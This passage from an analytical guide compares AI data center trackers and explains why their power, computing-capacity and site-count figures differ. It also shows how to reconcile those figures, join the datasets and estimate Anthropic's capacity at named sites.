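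Another calculation fits just as well as this one. Adding Colossus 1 to Epoch AI's planned IT power for Colossus 2 gives 2,116 MW, or 2,857 MW of facility power at the same ratio. At least one of these matches must be a coincidence. The first explanation is more plausible because Cleanview's profile gives Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separate figures. But it can't be confirmed without a list of the buildings included in the 2,844 MW, so the gap remains unexplained. Anyone with access to Cleanview's project pages should check which buildings are included before using the figure.

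### Two rankings from early 2026

At the start of 2026, Data Center Richness compared Epoch AI's data with a SemiAnalysis video on the ten largest AI data centers. Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW and SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, but the two rankings measured different things.

Epoch AI had put 17 sites on a timeline, partly a forecast, of when each would reach 1 GW. The order depends on speed as well as size, so a campus that stops at 1.1 GW can come before one that reaches 3 GW a year later. On Epoch AI's current timeline, New Carlisle had 626 MW of IT power, or 751 MW of facility power, at the end of December 2025.

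Data Center Richness described the threshold as 1 GW of IT power, but Epoch AI had announced dates for reaching 1 GW of total facility power. Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle reached the two thresholds seven months apart.

SemiAnalysis ranked sites by size and treated several campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if high-speed networks let them train a model together. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus ranked highest. Both also run ordinary cloud services, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the Columbus cluster had more than 1 GW in total but only about 500 MW for AI. Epoch AI splits the Columbus cluster into separate entries.

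New Carlisle's fourth place has two likely explanations. If SemiAnalysis included cloud services in the ranking, Google's gigawatt around Columbus would easily put it ahead of New Carlisle. If SemiAnalysis counted only AI, New Carlisle must have had less than about 500 MW. That would be possible if SemiAnalysis hadn't yet counted the four buildings that Epoch AI estimates opened on December 23, because Epoch AI's timeline gives the campus 398 MW of IT power until then. The power figure SemiAnalysis used for New Carlisle would show which explanation is right, but Data Center Richness doesn't report it.

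Some rankings don't contain enough information to support their order. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* lists Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin seventh, at more than 350 MW, and another site eighth, at more than 300 MW. Both numbers are minimums, so the eighth site could be larger.

### How the order changes with the unit

On November 27, New Carlisle led Epoch AI's database by IT power, but it came last of these three campuses by computing capacity:

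| Measure | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 946 MW | 824 MW |
| Facility power, calculated | 1,244 MW | 1,324 MW | 1,154 MW |
| Computing capacity | 818,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e |

Which campus ranks first depends on whether the comparison uses IT power or facility power. An Amazon campus leads by IT power, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 leads by facility power because Epoch AI assumes that Amazon needs less power for cooling and other overheads than SpaceXAI does.

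The larger reversal comes from differences between the chips. New Carlisle mostly uses Amazon's Trainium2, while the other two campuses use Nvidia's B200 and B300. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle have about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI lists them at 398 MW and 300,000 H100e, so each chip accounts for about 800 watts and 0.6 H100e. An Nvidia GPU at Abilene accounts for 2,044 watts and 2.5 H100e, which is about two and a half times as much power as a Trainium2 chip but about four times as much computing capacity.

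Epoch AI's publications can appear to contradict each other. Its power ranking of November 6 put New Carlisle first, while a report published the same day called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center. Both were correct because they used different units. By November 30, Colossus 2 also led by IT power, so an article from that month may correctly name either campus as the largest.

Ranking campuses by planned capacity gives yet another order. In the November 6 ranking, which used each campus's capacity once finished, New Carlisle was second, Colossus 2 was fifth, and Abilene was not in the top five.

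### Assumptions about chips

If two figures cover the same buildings and use the same unit and boundary, any remaining difference comes from different evidence or judgments. The assumed type of chip is often the most important choice in estimates of computing capacity.

New Carlisle's entry lists only Trainium2 as the chip in use, but Epoch AI appears to have assumed a newer chip for Buildings 17 and 18. The first 16 buildings have about 750 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Buildings 17 and 18 add 132,000 H100e and 127 MW, or about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, which is nearly the same ratio as for the planned buildings, where Epoch AI assumes Trainium3.

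If Buildings 17 and 18 contain Trainium2 chips, they would add only about 96,000 H100e, and the campus would have 782,000 instead of 818,000. The power figure wouldn't change. The chip type makes a much larger difference for the 14 planned buildings. Epoch AI projects that they will add 928,000 H100e, but with Trainium2 they would add about 670,000.

The power needed per chip can also differ between sites that use the same hardware. Epoch AI's figures work out to 2,173 watts of IT power per GPU for the first cluster at Colossus 2, compared with 2,044 watts at Abilene. The estimates rely on statements from different companies, which may have rounded their numbers or included different equipment. If another tracker applied one standard value to both sites, its results would differ slightly from Epoch AI's even if it counted the same chips.

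### Assumptions about cooling

Analysts usually agree on how many cooling units they see. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 on September 8. Both concluded that this was enough for about 200 MW, or roughly 1.7 MW per chiller. This agreement doesn't show that 1.7 MW is right, because both estimates will be too low if the chillers can remove more heat than both firms assumed.

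Trackers can test the assumption against other evidence. For June 2026, Epoch AI had three estimates of the IT power at Colossus 2: about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment, about 900 MW based on the gas turbines, and 946 MW based on the chips in SpaceX's filing. It used the chip-based estimate. A tracker that relied on cooling alone would have listed a figure 10% lower, even if it had counted the cooling equipment correctly.

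Cooling estimates are more useful for rejecting very large claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed 1 GW for Colossus 2, but Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling in satellite images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. For the claim to be true, the equipment would have had to perform almost three times as well as Epoch AI assumed. The site was probably using less than 350 MW, because one new set of cooling units was still unfinished. Epoch AI's current timeline lists 239 MW of IT power for the campus in January 2026.

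Forecasts also depend on assumptions about cooling. In August, Epoch AI expected the planned cooling equipment at Colossus 2 to support about 1,390 MW, but it forecast 1,531 MW of IT power because it assumed SpaceXAI might bring in mobile coolers. Without that assumption, another analyst could reasonably have forecast about 1,390 MW.

Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle have no external fans to count, so the close match with Cleanview there isn't evidence of how well either tracker interprets cooling equipment.

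### Whether a finished building is running

Trackers need a rule for when to start counting a building that looks finished but may not be running yet, and moving that date by a few months can substantially change a campus's total.

Epoch AI cut its estimate of the Abilene campus's facility power from 0.6 to 0.3 GW after Oracle's April post led it to count two operating buildings instead of four. The corrected article still includes the estimate that four of the eight buildings are operational, which is twice the number behind the new power figure.

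Epoch AI now dates Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23, about a month after Oracle's post. Cleanview reported that they still weren't online in June and listed Building 3 as planned in August. These positions can't all be right, unless Cleanview hadn't updated the August entry. The status is also hard to interpret because, according to Cleanview's documentation, "planned" can apply to any project that isn't operating yet, from an empty field to a finished building waiting for its chips.

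The disagreement is over whether two buildings, Buildings 3 and 4, were operating in June. If they were, Abilene had 412 MW of IT power that month; if not, it had 206 MW. Oracle could settle the question by publishing the date each building started operating. Its September announcement that it had delivered six buildings shows that Buildings 3 and 4 were ready by then, but does not include their opening dates.

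### Six estimates for one building

Different sources can produce a wide range even when a single team interprets all of them. The six estimates that Epoch AI compared for Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Some came from reports of the site's power, and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. For all eight buildings, the range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW:

| Estimate | Facility power per building | Facility power for eight buildings |
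|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's lowest | 139 MW | 1,112 MW |
| Based on Oracle's IT power, at a peak PUE of 1.4 | 144 MW | 1,154 MW |
| Epoch AI's choice from the six | 147 MW | 1,176 MW |
| Cleanview's | 150 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Epoch AI's highest | 190 MW | 1,520 MW |

The highest of Epoch AI's six estimates is 37% above the lowest, so the 4% gap with Cleanview is small by comparison. Cleanview's figure of 150 MW is well within the range of those estimates.

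The choice among the six estimates could also have changed Abilene's ranking. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 190 MW per building corresponds to 1,086 MW of IT power for the campus. That would have made Abilene the largest AI data center in the database on November 27, ahead of New Carlisle. The lowest estimate would have given 794 MW and left Abilene in third place.

Oracle's later figure makes the high estimate unlikely. With 103 MW of IT power, a building would need a peak PUE of 1.84 to reach 190 MW, far above the usual range of 1.2 to 1.4. Epoch AI had to change its own estimate only slightly. According to its update log, on October 28 it lowered the campus's planned IT power from 843 to 824 MW, or from about 105 to 103 MW per building. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this reduces the total power per building from 147 MW, the figure Epoch AI had chosen, to 144 MW.

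## Explaining different national and world totals

National and world totals differ far more than the figures for single campuses. The largest of these four is about thirty times the smallest:

| Source | Total | Area | What it includes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW of facility power | World | Operating capacity at 96 AI sites | November 27, 2026 |
| 451 Research | 64.4 GW of grid power | US | Hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining data centers | 2025 |
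| Sightline Climate | 190 GW | World | Pipeline of 777 projects above 50 MW, announced since 2024 | February 2026 |
| Cleanview | 461 GW | US | Operating and planned data centers | October 8, 2026 |

The Cleanview figure comes from its public *Free Data Center Tracker Tool*. SemiAnalysis reports an even larger total of over a terawatt (1,000 GW) in requests to US utilities from large power users. It says this is twice the December 2025 total and considers most of it highly speculative.

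### Where the factor of thirty comes from

Most of the spread disappears in three steps, using the totals from 451 Research and Epoch AI as stepping stones:

| Step | Total before | Total after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove planned capacity | 461 GW | 64.4 GW | 7.2 times |
| Keep only the AI sites that Epoch AI lists | 64.4 GW | 19.6 GW | 3.3 times |
| Convert facility power to IT power | 19.6 GW | 15.1 GW | 1.3 times |

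The first step is the largest, but it is also rough. Cleanview's free page counts operating and planned data centers but doesn't give the megawatts for each group, so the operating capacity here is 451 Research's figure. That leaves about 397 GW of Cleanview's total, or 86%, that doesn't exist yet. The 451 Research figure is for 2025, and its forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 23% a year, which would give 79 GW in 2026. Plans would still make up more than 80% of Cleanview's total.

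The second step removes ordinary cloud computing and crypto mining, but it also moves from the United States to the world and from 2025 to late 2026. Epoch AI's list covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing power. If the missing sites needed the same power per unit of computing, all the world's AI data centers would have about 43 GW of facility power. The real figure is probably higher, because many of the missing sites are likely to have older, less efficient chips.

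Which state ranks first also depends on whether a source counts all data centers or only those for AI. 451 Research expects Virginia's data centers to need 16.6 GW of grid power in 2026 and Texas's 13.5 GW, according to S&P Global. Epoch AI lists 14 AI sites in Texas and seven in Virginia, where many data centers run ordinary cloud services.

Totals that leave out hyperscalers' own buildings can be smaller still. The real estate firm CBRE reports that capacity in the primary US markets reached 10.9 GW in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026), which is less than 451 Research's figure for Virginia alone. CBRE also gives a vacancy rate of 1.4%, which suggests that its total covers space companies can lease and excludes data centers that companies such as Google build for themselves.

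### How one country can exceed the world

Cleanview's US total is 2.4 times Sightline Climate's world total. Sightline's inclusion rules are stricter, and Cleanview also counts data centers that have been running for years. Those running sites can't explain the whole gap, because subtracting 64 or even 79 GW for them still leaves over 380 GW of plans in one country, twice Sightline's pipeline for the world. The firms may also differ in how early they accept a project. Cleanview's total is eight months newer and could include some double counting, as can happen with the older entries for phases of Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

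World totals for operating data centers also differ. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) from JLL, another real estate firm, gives regional figures for 2025 that add up to 102 GW, with 49 GW in the Americas, 32 GW in Asia and the Pacific, and 21 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. JLL expects the world total to roughly double by 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the world's data centers at about 50 GW through 2024.

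One year of construction is far too little to explain the gap. Sightline Climate recorded nearly 6 GW coming online in 2025, according to Axios. Sightline's rules exclude many projects, but the true figure would have to be almost nine times as high to close the gap. JLL includes "on-prem" data centers, which organizations run on their own premises, and these may account for part of the difference. Without knowing how much they add, a reader can't reconcile the two totals.

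JLL's 49 GW for all the Americas also seems to contradict 451 Research's 64.4 GW for the United States alone, but the two figures may measure different kinds of power. 451 Research's figure is facility power. If JLL's is IT power, a peak PUE of 1.3 would raise it to 64 GW. However, JLL's region includes Canada and Latin America, while 451 Research adds crypto mining, so the totals would match this closely only if those differences canceled out.

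### Gigawatts of demand and terawatt-hours of electricity

A figure for "demand" may mean either capacity or average use. If US data centers had drawn 451 Research's figure of 64.4 GW throughout 2025, they would have used 564 terawatt-hours (TWh), which would be high. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the World Resources Institute found that institutions' projections for 2030 range from about 200 to over 1,000 TWh. The 451 Research figure seems more likely to be close to a peak or to the capacity that utilities have to provide.

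*So much for green AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a Harvard study's finding that 403 US hyperscale data centers use more electricity than Michigan. Michigan uses roughly 100 TWh a year, an average of 11.4 GW. That average is less than a fifth of 451 Research's 64.4 GW, but the Harvard figure covers fewer kinds of data centers and measures actual average use, so both figures could be right.

National averages also don't show where the electricity is used. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that hyperscale facilities account for at least 10% of the electricity sold in four or more states.

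Forecasts for 2030 have the same ambiguity. 451 Research expects US data centers to need 183.2 GW of grid power, while BloombergNEF expects demand of about 118 GW (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). Crypto mining and a difference between peak and average demand could each explain some of why 451 Research's forecast is 55% higher, but the two firms may also disagree about growth.

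### Which totals a reader can compare

Some pairs need only a conversion, while others need data that the publishers don't release with their totals.

| Pair | What a fair comparison needs | Can a reader do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 15.1 and 19.6 GW | The peak PUE, which averages 1.3 across the sites | Yes |
| 451 Research's 183 GW and BloombergNEF's 118 GW, both for the US in 2030 | The amount of crypto mining, and whether each figure is a peak or an average | Roughly; some real disagreement may remain |
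| Cleanview's 461 GW and Sightline Climate's 190 GW | Only unfinished US projects above 50 MW, announced since 2024, on the same date | Only with access to both databases |
| 451 Research's 64.4 GW and Epoch AI's 19.6 GW | The AI share of the first and the US share of the second | Not from the totals |
| JLL's 102 GW and SemiAnalysis's 50 GW | The amount of on-premises capacity, and the same year and unit | Not from the totals |

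Dividing 19.6 by 64.4 does not give AI's share of data center power, because 19.6 is part of the world's AI capacity in 2026 and 64.4 is US capacity of all kinds in 2025. The result, 30%, looks plausible but would be close to the true share only by luck.

### Why site counts mislead

Counts of data centers depend even more on definitions than totals in gigawatts do. Cleanview's tracker lists 4,649 data centers on 1,567 campuses, or about three per campus. A newspaper could correctly report either number as the amount of US data center development. Someone who mistakenly multiplied the 4,649 data centers by 294 MW, the average for a campus in the October total, would get about 1,370 GW, three times Cleanview's own total.

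Cleanview's free page gave another count on October 8, listing 3,739 data centers. Of these, 1,333 were operating and 2,359 were planned, which leaves 47 in neither group. The 910 extra data centers in the larger count could be newly found projects, or buildings that the tracker used to list together, so they don't show that construction has surged.

Site counts also understate how much of the total capacity is speculative. On October 8, planned sites made up 63% of Cleanview's entries but probably more than 80% of its capacity, because the average planned site is much larger. If the operating sites have a combined capacity of 64.4 GW, the 451 Research figure, they would average 48 MW each, compared with 168 MW for the planned ones.

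Counts of "hyperscale" data centers also differ in scope and definition. Harvard's study includes 403 sites in the United States, while Synergy Research Group's 2025 count of 1,136 is worldwide and depends on which companies it classes as hyperscale. Neither count is a good guide to size. Harvard's sites draw about 28 MW each on average if together they use about as much electricity as Michigan. The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list would average between 122 and 163 MW, using Epoch's assumption that data centers draw 60 to 80% of their capacity. Epoch's list could therefore represent more electricity use than Harvard's, with about a quarter as many sites.

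### The 183 GW projection

Totals become harder to interpret once other people build on them. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper written for a Brookings Institution conference, estimates that developers will complete 183 GW of US data centers by 2032 and another 118 GW later. It puts total investment from 2025 to 2032 at about $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of US economic output a year.

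Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is easy to confuse with 451 Research's forecast because both contain the number 183. Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 GW of new capacity by 2032. About 57 GW is already installed, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026), so the total in 2032 would be 240 GW. 451 Research's 183.2 GW is total demand in 2030, including demand from existing data centers. Its forecast increase from 2025 is 119 GW, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's 118 GW for projects finished after 2032, but both matches are coincidental and don't show that the two forecasts agree.

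In an earlier draft, from March, Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that US capacity could grow by "as much as 200 gigawatts" from 2026 to 2032, compared with about 50 GW installed and 36 GW under construction. The source was the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory. It combines commercial data, including listings from the directory Baxtel, with maps of transmission lines and fiber networks. Baxtel is therefore not a fully independent check on the March figure.

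By September, the installed base, the pipeline and the share of economic output had all changed, so the 183 GW may not come from the same snapshot of the laboratory's data. Van Nieuwerburgh released another version as a working paper in October. Anyone who cites the projection should give the draft's date.

### From gigawatts to trillions of dollars

Van Nieuwerburgh prices the buildout using a representative 200 MW campus that costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for IT equipment. At that rate of $41 billion per gigawatt, 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion, which is $2.8 trillion short of the $10.3 trillion total. Unless the paper also assumes rising costs, the difference must be mainly money spent before the end of 2032 on projects that open later. More than a quarter of the investment would then be for data centers outside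 the headline 183 GW.

The total cost also depends on whether capacity is measured as facility power or IT power. The representative campus has 200 MW of facility power and about 167 MW of IT power. Converted to facility power, Epoch AI's cost estimate is around $30 billion per gigawatt, which would reduce the cost of 183 GW to $5.5 trillion.

It is also unclear how much of the buildout is for AI. The March draft describes its 200 GW as data center capacity in general, but applies to all of it the cost of an AI training campus that devotes about 70% of its capacity to GPUs. If part of the pipeline is for ordinary cloud services, which need cheaper equipment, the draft overestimates the investment.

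The September paper adds that the buildout would "double the electricity consumption of the entire U.S. residential sector." It equates a continuous load of 200 MW with 170,000 average households. At that rate, 183 GW of data centers running continuously at full power would match about 156 million households, more than the country has. At 60 to 80% of capacity, they would match 93 to 124 million. The doubling claim therefore depends on data centers running close to full power all year.

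### How much depends on unbuilt projects

The March calculation multiplies the full 200 GW by the cost per gigawatt to get $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of economic output a year. It applies no discount for unbuilt projects.

Several discounts are possible. Federal Reserve economists found that developers had historically abandoned about a third of planned data centers (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*). The Uptime Institute expects giant campuses to use only a quarter of their planned power. The table applies both rates to the March pipeline, on the assumption that the 36 GW under construction is part of the 200 GW and will all open, so the discount affects only the other 164 GW.

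| Share of unbuilt capacity completed by 2032 | New capacity | Cost | Share of economic output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 GW | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| Two-thirds | 145 GW | $6.0 trillion | 2.0% |
| One-quarter | 77 GW | $3.2 trillion | 1.1% |

The March draft's comparison of the AI buildout with US railroad investment depends on how many planned projects developers complete. Railroad investment averaged 2.4% of economic output from 1865 to 1890. The AI buildout is larger if developers complete every project, but smaller if they abandon a third of those they haven't started. If they complete only a quarter, it would be about the size of electrification, at 1.1% of output.

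Cutting the September estimate of 3.63% by a third would also bring it to 2.4%. That cut is justified only if the 183 GW doesn't already allow for failed projects. Reuters describes the 183 GW as a conservative estimate, so it may already include such a discount, and applying the discount twice would make the result too low.

Delays affect a total with a distant deadline less than cancellations do. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72% of data centers due within four quarters had opened on time, and it expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to do so. But a project due in 2027 can be several years late and still count toward a 2032 total. Any delay to a project due in late 2032 would only move it from Van Nieuwerburgh's 183 GW to the 118 GW completed later, while cancelling it would remove it from both.

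BloombergNEF's forecast is a useful check because it starts from chips and so should depend less on developers' announcements. It puts US demand at 207 GW in 2033, or 86% of the 240 GW of capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply for the end of 2032. The two forecasts are compatible because data centers draw less than their full capacity. If developers added only the 77 GW in the most pessimistic case, the US would have about 130 GW of capacity, and BloombergNEF's forecast would be far too high.

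## Choosing and combining trackers for a given question

The choice of tracker depends on whether a question concerns chips, megawatts, companies or dates.

| Question | Start with | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| Which operating AI site is the largest? | Epoch AI's AI data centers | How SemiAnalysis groups nearby campuses |
| How much load is planned in one county? | Cleanview | County permits and utility filings |
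| How much computing capacity does one AI developer use? | Epoch AI's estimates for developers | Named sites |
| How late are projects across the industry? | SynMax | Sightline Climate and SemiAnalysis |

Epoch AI's database helps identify the largest site because it separates running buildings from planned ones and estimates computing capacity as well as power. In the November 30 copy, Colossus 2 led on both measures, so choosing between them no longer changed the answer. The answer could still depend on where a site's boundary is drawn, since SemiAnalysis combines several Google campuses into one cluster.

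Epoch AI is a poor source for planned load because it leaves out most projects that haven't broken ground. Cleanview's *US Data Center Map* covers planned projects as well as those under construction or operating, and is updated weekly. Some counties also publish their own data. Prince William County, Virginia's dashboard lists 31 data center buildings under construction, according to the AI Buildout Frontier project's *Grid Feasibility Index v1.0* (2026). The index also gives the county a queue of 970 MW, but that figure comes from a Berkeley Lab database and covers power plants and batteries waiting to connect to the grid rather than data center load. Even a signed contract for power may overstate near-term load, because the local utility, Dominion, can hold deliveries below the contracted amount for up to seven years.

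A list of sites will usually miss some of an AI developer's computing capacity, since developers rent much of it at undisclosed locations. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate estimates of what each leading developer rents or uses, with 90% intervals. Ownership data can't replace these estimates because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google, by contrast, owns many chips that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, can't use. Epoch AI could only estimate that DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 was between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100e.

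Measuring delays requires the original target dates and a list that includes projects that never started. SynMax keeps both original and current dates. Epoch AI's list would understate delays across the industry, because it includes planned sites only after construction has begun and completion looks likely. The list is more useful for checking a single site. At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in New York State, the developer TeraWulf expected its third new AI building to have power by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* forecasts full operation on March 31, 2027, partly because the second building took longer than planned.

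### When agreement is not confirmation

Two trackers that agree may have copied the same source. Globaia and AIAIAI.FYI both republish Epoch AI's figures and credit Epoch AI. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes a tracker that starts from Epoch AI's two databases and adds permits, property records and press coverage. A figure in that tracker supports Epoch AI's only if it comes from one of the added records.

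Two of the three data center layers on the AI Buildout Frontier project's map are Epoch AI databases, and the third is OpenStreetMap. The project calls the three layers "independent datasets", but a site that appears in both Epoch AI layers has not had two independent checks, especially since Epoch AI used the older database to find sites for the newer one.

An exact match between two trackers' figures can reveal copying even when a website doesn't name its source, because separate estimates are unlikely to agree so closely. DC Radar lists 686,000 H100e for New Carlisle, the same number Epoch AI used from March until October 19.

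Trackers can also share a source without copying each other. Epoch AI and Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 1* both name Anthropic as the site's user, but both almost certainly rely on one announcement in May 2026 that Anthropic would get more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs (Quartz, 2026). The evidence for the GPU count is a little better, because earlier statements by Elon Musk and others had already added up to 230,000.

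Epoch AI finds some of its sites through other databases. It learned from Aterio about Goodnight, a data center developed by Crusoe, so the two listings count as one discovery. Epoch AI's size estimate can still be separate evidence if it comes from images or permits that Aterio didn't use.

Some of Epoch AI's own data may also be circular. Epoch AI uses chip-ownership estimates to guess a site's chips, but those estimates for SpaceXAI and, in part, Amazon come from its analysis of their sites. A wrong guess about one Amazon building could enter the ownership data and then seem to support the same guess about the next building.

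To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the independent part of the ownership data. For hyperscalers' Nvidia chips, it starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the results slightly based on each company's capital spending.

This keeps circular reasoning out of the site estimates, but a reader can still reintroduce it by checking the finished datasets against each other. The estimates for SpaceXAI's sites should roughly add up to its ownership total even if both are wrong. Microsoft is a better test because its ownership total comes from sales and spending, although Epoch AI doesn't list every Microsoft site.

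### Finding the original source

Epoch AI's site pages list their sources, and the notes beside each date often explain where a particular number came from. Tracing each number separately is best, because one entry can mix strong and weak evidence.

For example, in Globaia's copy of the data, Epoch AI's note on SpaceXAI's chips in an Atlanta building owned by QTS cites Business Insider for 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s. Business Insider took these numbers from documents submitted to Develop Fulton, the county's development authority, so the article and the tracker entry add no evidence about the number of chips beyond those documents. The evidence for the opening date is much weaker. Epoch AI chose February 2025 because the article appeared then, and calls the date tentative.

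A tracker's figure should be traced to a permit, a company statement, an image or other direct evidence. If the search ends at another tracker, the figure has no more support than that tracker provides. For a map without links, searching for the site's name together with the exact number often turns up the source.

### Joining two datasets

The safest way to combine datasets is to keep every original row unchanged and add a column with a common site ID. The matching then takes five steps:

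1. Match by location before name, using coordinates and street addresses.
2. Check older names, and compare developers, chip owners and users separately.
3. Choose one boundary for the site, such as the whole campus or one company's buildings.
4. Remove duplicates, including older phases that a later row already counts.
5. Keep the unit, as-of date and source beside every number.

Globaia's file gives coordinates and a surrounding rectangle for each Epoch AI site. The rectangle for the QTS building in Atlanta is only about 200 by 520 meters, so a pin at the center of the city would miss it. Even a directory entry with a pin inside the rectangle may not match Epoch AI's entry, because it could cover the whole building. SpaceXAI occupies only part of the building, and Epoch AI's 17 MW covers only SpaceXAI's chips.

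Lake Mariner requires almost every step. TeraWulf is developing the site, the cloud company Fluidstack leases buildings there, a company called AI XPV Platform owns some of the chips, and Anthropic probably uses them. Epoch AI places the site in Barker, while Lockwood, who keeps a list of Fluidstack projects, places it in Somerset, the town that contains the village of Barker. The records below all concern the same campus:

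| Source | Name | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, July 15 | Fluidstack Lake Mariner | 100 MW operating |
| Epoch AI, August 24 | Anthropic Lake Mariner | 42 MW operating |
| Epoch AI, September 3 | Core42 Lake Mariner | 58 MW operating |
| Lockwood | Lake Mariner CB-3 & CB-4 | 200 MW in two buildings |

Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* originally listed Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as users. Epoch AI then split the entry, and *Core42 Lake Mariner* now covers the part that G42 probably uses. The two newer figures add up to the old 100 MW, so combining the July copy with the later ones in one table would count the site twice. Lockwood's 200 MW covers Anthropic's first two buildings at the site, which Epoch AI puts at 210 MW when both are running. The sources therefore roughly agree, although 200 MW looks very different from 42 MW.

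Duplicates can also occur within one dataset. *Power & grid demand*, a page that republishes Epoch AI's deprecated GPU Clusters database, lists Phase 2 of Colossus 1 at 200,000 H100e and Phase 3 at 275,796. The Phase 3 figure includes the earlier chips, so adding the two rows gives about 476,000 H100e for a site that has about 276,000.

Mixed units and dates are harder to spot after data from different sources has been merged. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* lists Stargate Abilene at 824 MW "now" and 1,154 MW planned. The campus is finished, but because the first figure is IT power and the second is facility power, a reader could easily conclude that 330 MW remains to be built. DC Radar lists New Carlisle's planned 2,200 MW beside the 686,000 H100e already operating. Dividing the H100e figure by the planned power gives 312 H100e per megawatt, less than half of the 754 that Epoch AI's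 figures imply for the same date.

### What the licenses allow

Epoch AI lets anyone reuse and redistribute its data, including in a combined table, under a Creative Commons Attribution license. The license requires them to credit the source and authors and to note any changes they make to the data. It does not cover the commercial satellite photographs.

OpenStreetMap and the Open Source Data Center Atlas use the Open Database License. Anyone who publishes a database adapted from either generally has to offer it under the same license. This could apply to a table that fills in missing coordinates from OpenStreetMap, so it may be simpler to publish the table and the coordinates separately. UnGovr uses the atlas only to identify sites for research and republishes none of its data.

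Wikidata waives its rights, and US federal data are generally in the public domain. Customers of commercial trackers may publish only what their contracts allow. A combined table should have a license column, because one restricted source can limit what the table's compiler may share.

### Anthropic's capacity at named sites

Suppose a reader wants to know how much operating computing capacity can be tied to Anthropic at named sites. Epoch AI names Anthropic as a user of at least six:

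| Site | Confidence that Anthropic is a user | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Confident | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Confident | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Likely | 210 MW | 293,000 H100e |
| Madison, Mississippi | Speculative | 284 MW | 214,000 H100e |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | Speculative | 228 MW | 171,000 H100e |
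| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Confident, but shared | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |

The Mississippi figures come from Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland*. For Lake Mariner, the table uses the October 31 figure from Epoch AI's update log because the August entry is out of date.

Leaving out Colossus 2 for now, the low figure counts only the confident sites, New Carlisle and Colossus 1, which together have 1.09 million H100e and 1,377 MW of IT power. Adding Lake Mariner raises the total to 1.39 million H100e. The high figure also includes the two speculative sites, for a total of 1.77 million H100e and 2,099 MW.

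Colossus 2 affects the total more than all the uncertain labels combined. Epoch AI names Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as its users, but doesn't divide the capacity among them. Counting the whole site would give a total of 3.25 million H100e, which is too high because Anthropic shares the site, while leaving it out makes the low figure too low. Without that breakdown, the clearest answer is 1.09 to 1.77 million H100e, plus an unknown share of Colossus 2.

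Both figures include buildings that Epoch AI assumes have opened. The latest increases at New Carlisle and Lake Mariner match earlier forecasts for dates that had since arrived. Without those increases, the range would be 0.96 to 1.41 million H100e.

The chip table allows a more careful version of this calculation because Epoch AI records a user for each dated row of chips. A reader can select Anthropic's current rows and convert the chips to H100e. At Lake Mariner, for example, 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips, at about 2.33 H100e each, equal about 293,000 H100e. The table could also show how users divide a site, if Epoch AI knows the split.

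Recording when each user had a site matters even more for historical totals. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024. But Anthropic didn't announce its deal until May 2026, and Epoch AI assumes Anthropic started using the site that June. Applying the current user to earlier rows would credit Anthropic with capacity it didn't have.

Some outside evidence suggests that at least one speculative site belongs in the total. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. At roughly 0.6 H100e per chip, that is about 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI's timeline listed 300,000 H100e at New Carlisle and 214,000 at Madison at that time, so New Carlisle alone could account for only half of the 600,000. The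 86,000 not covered by either site might be in Pennsylvania or come from rounding.

No Pennsylvania site is among the six. Other gaps are likely:

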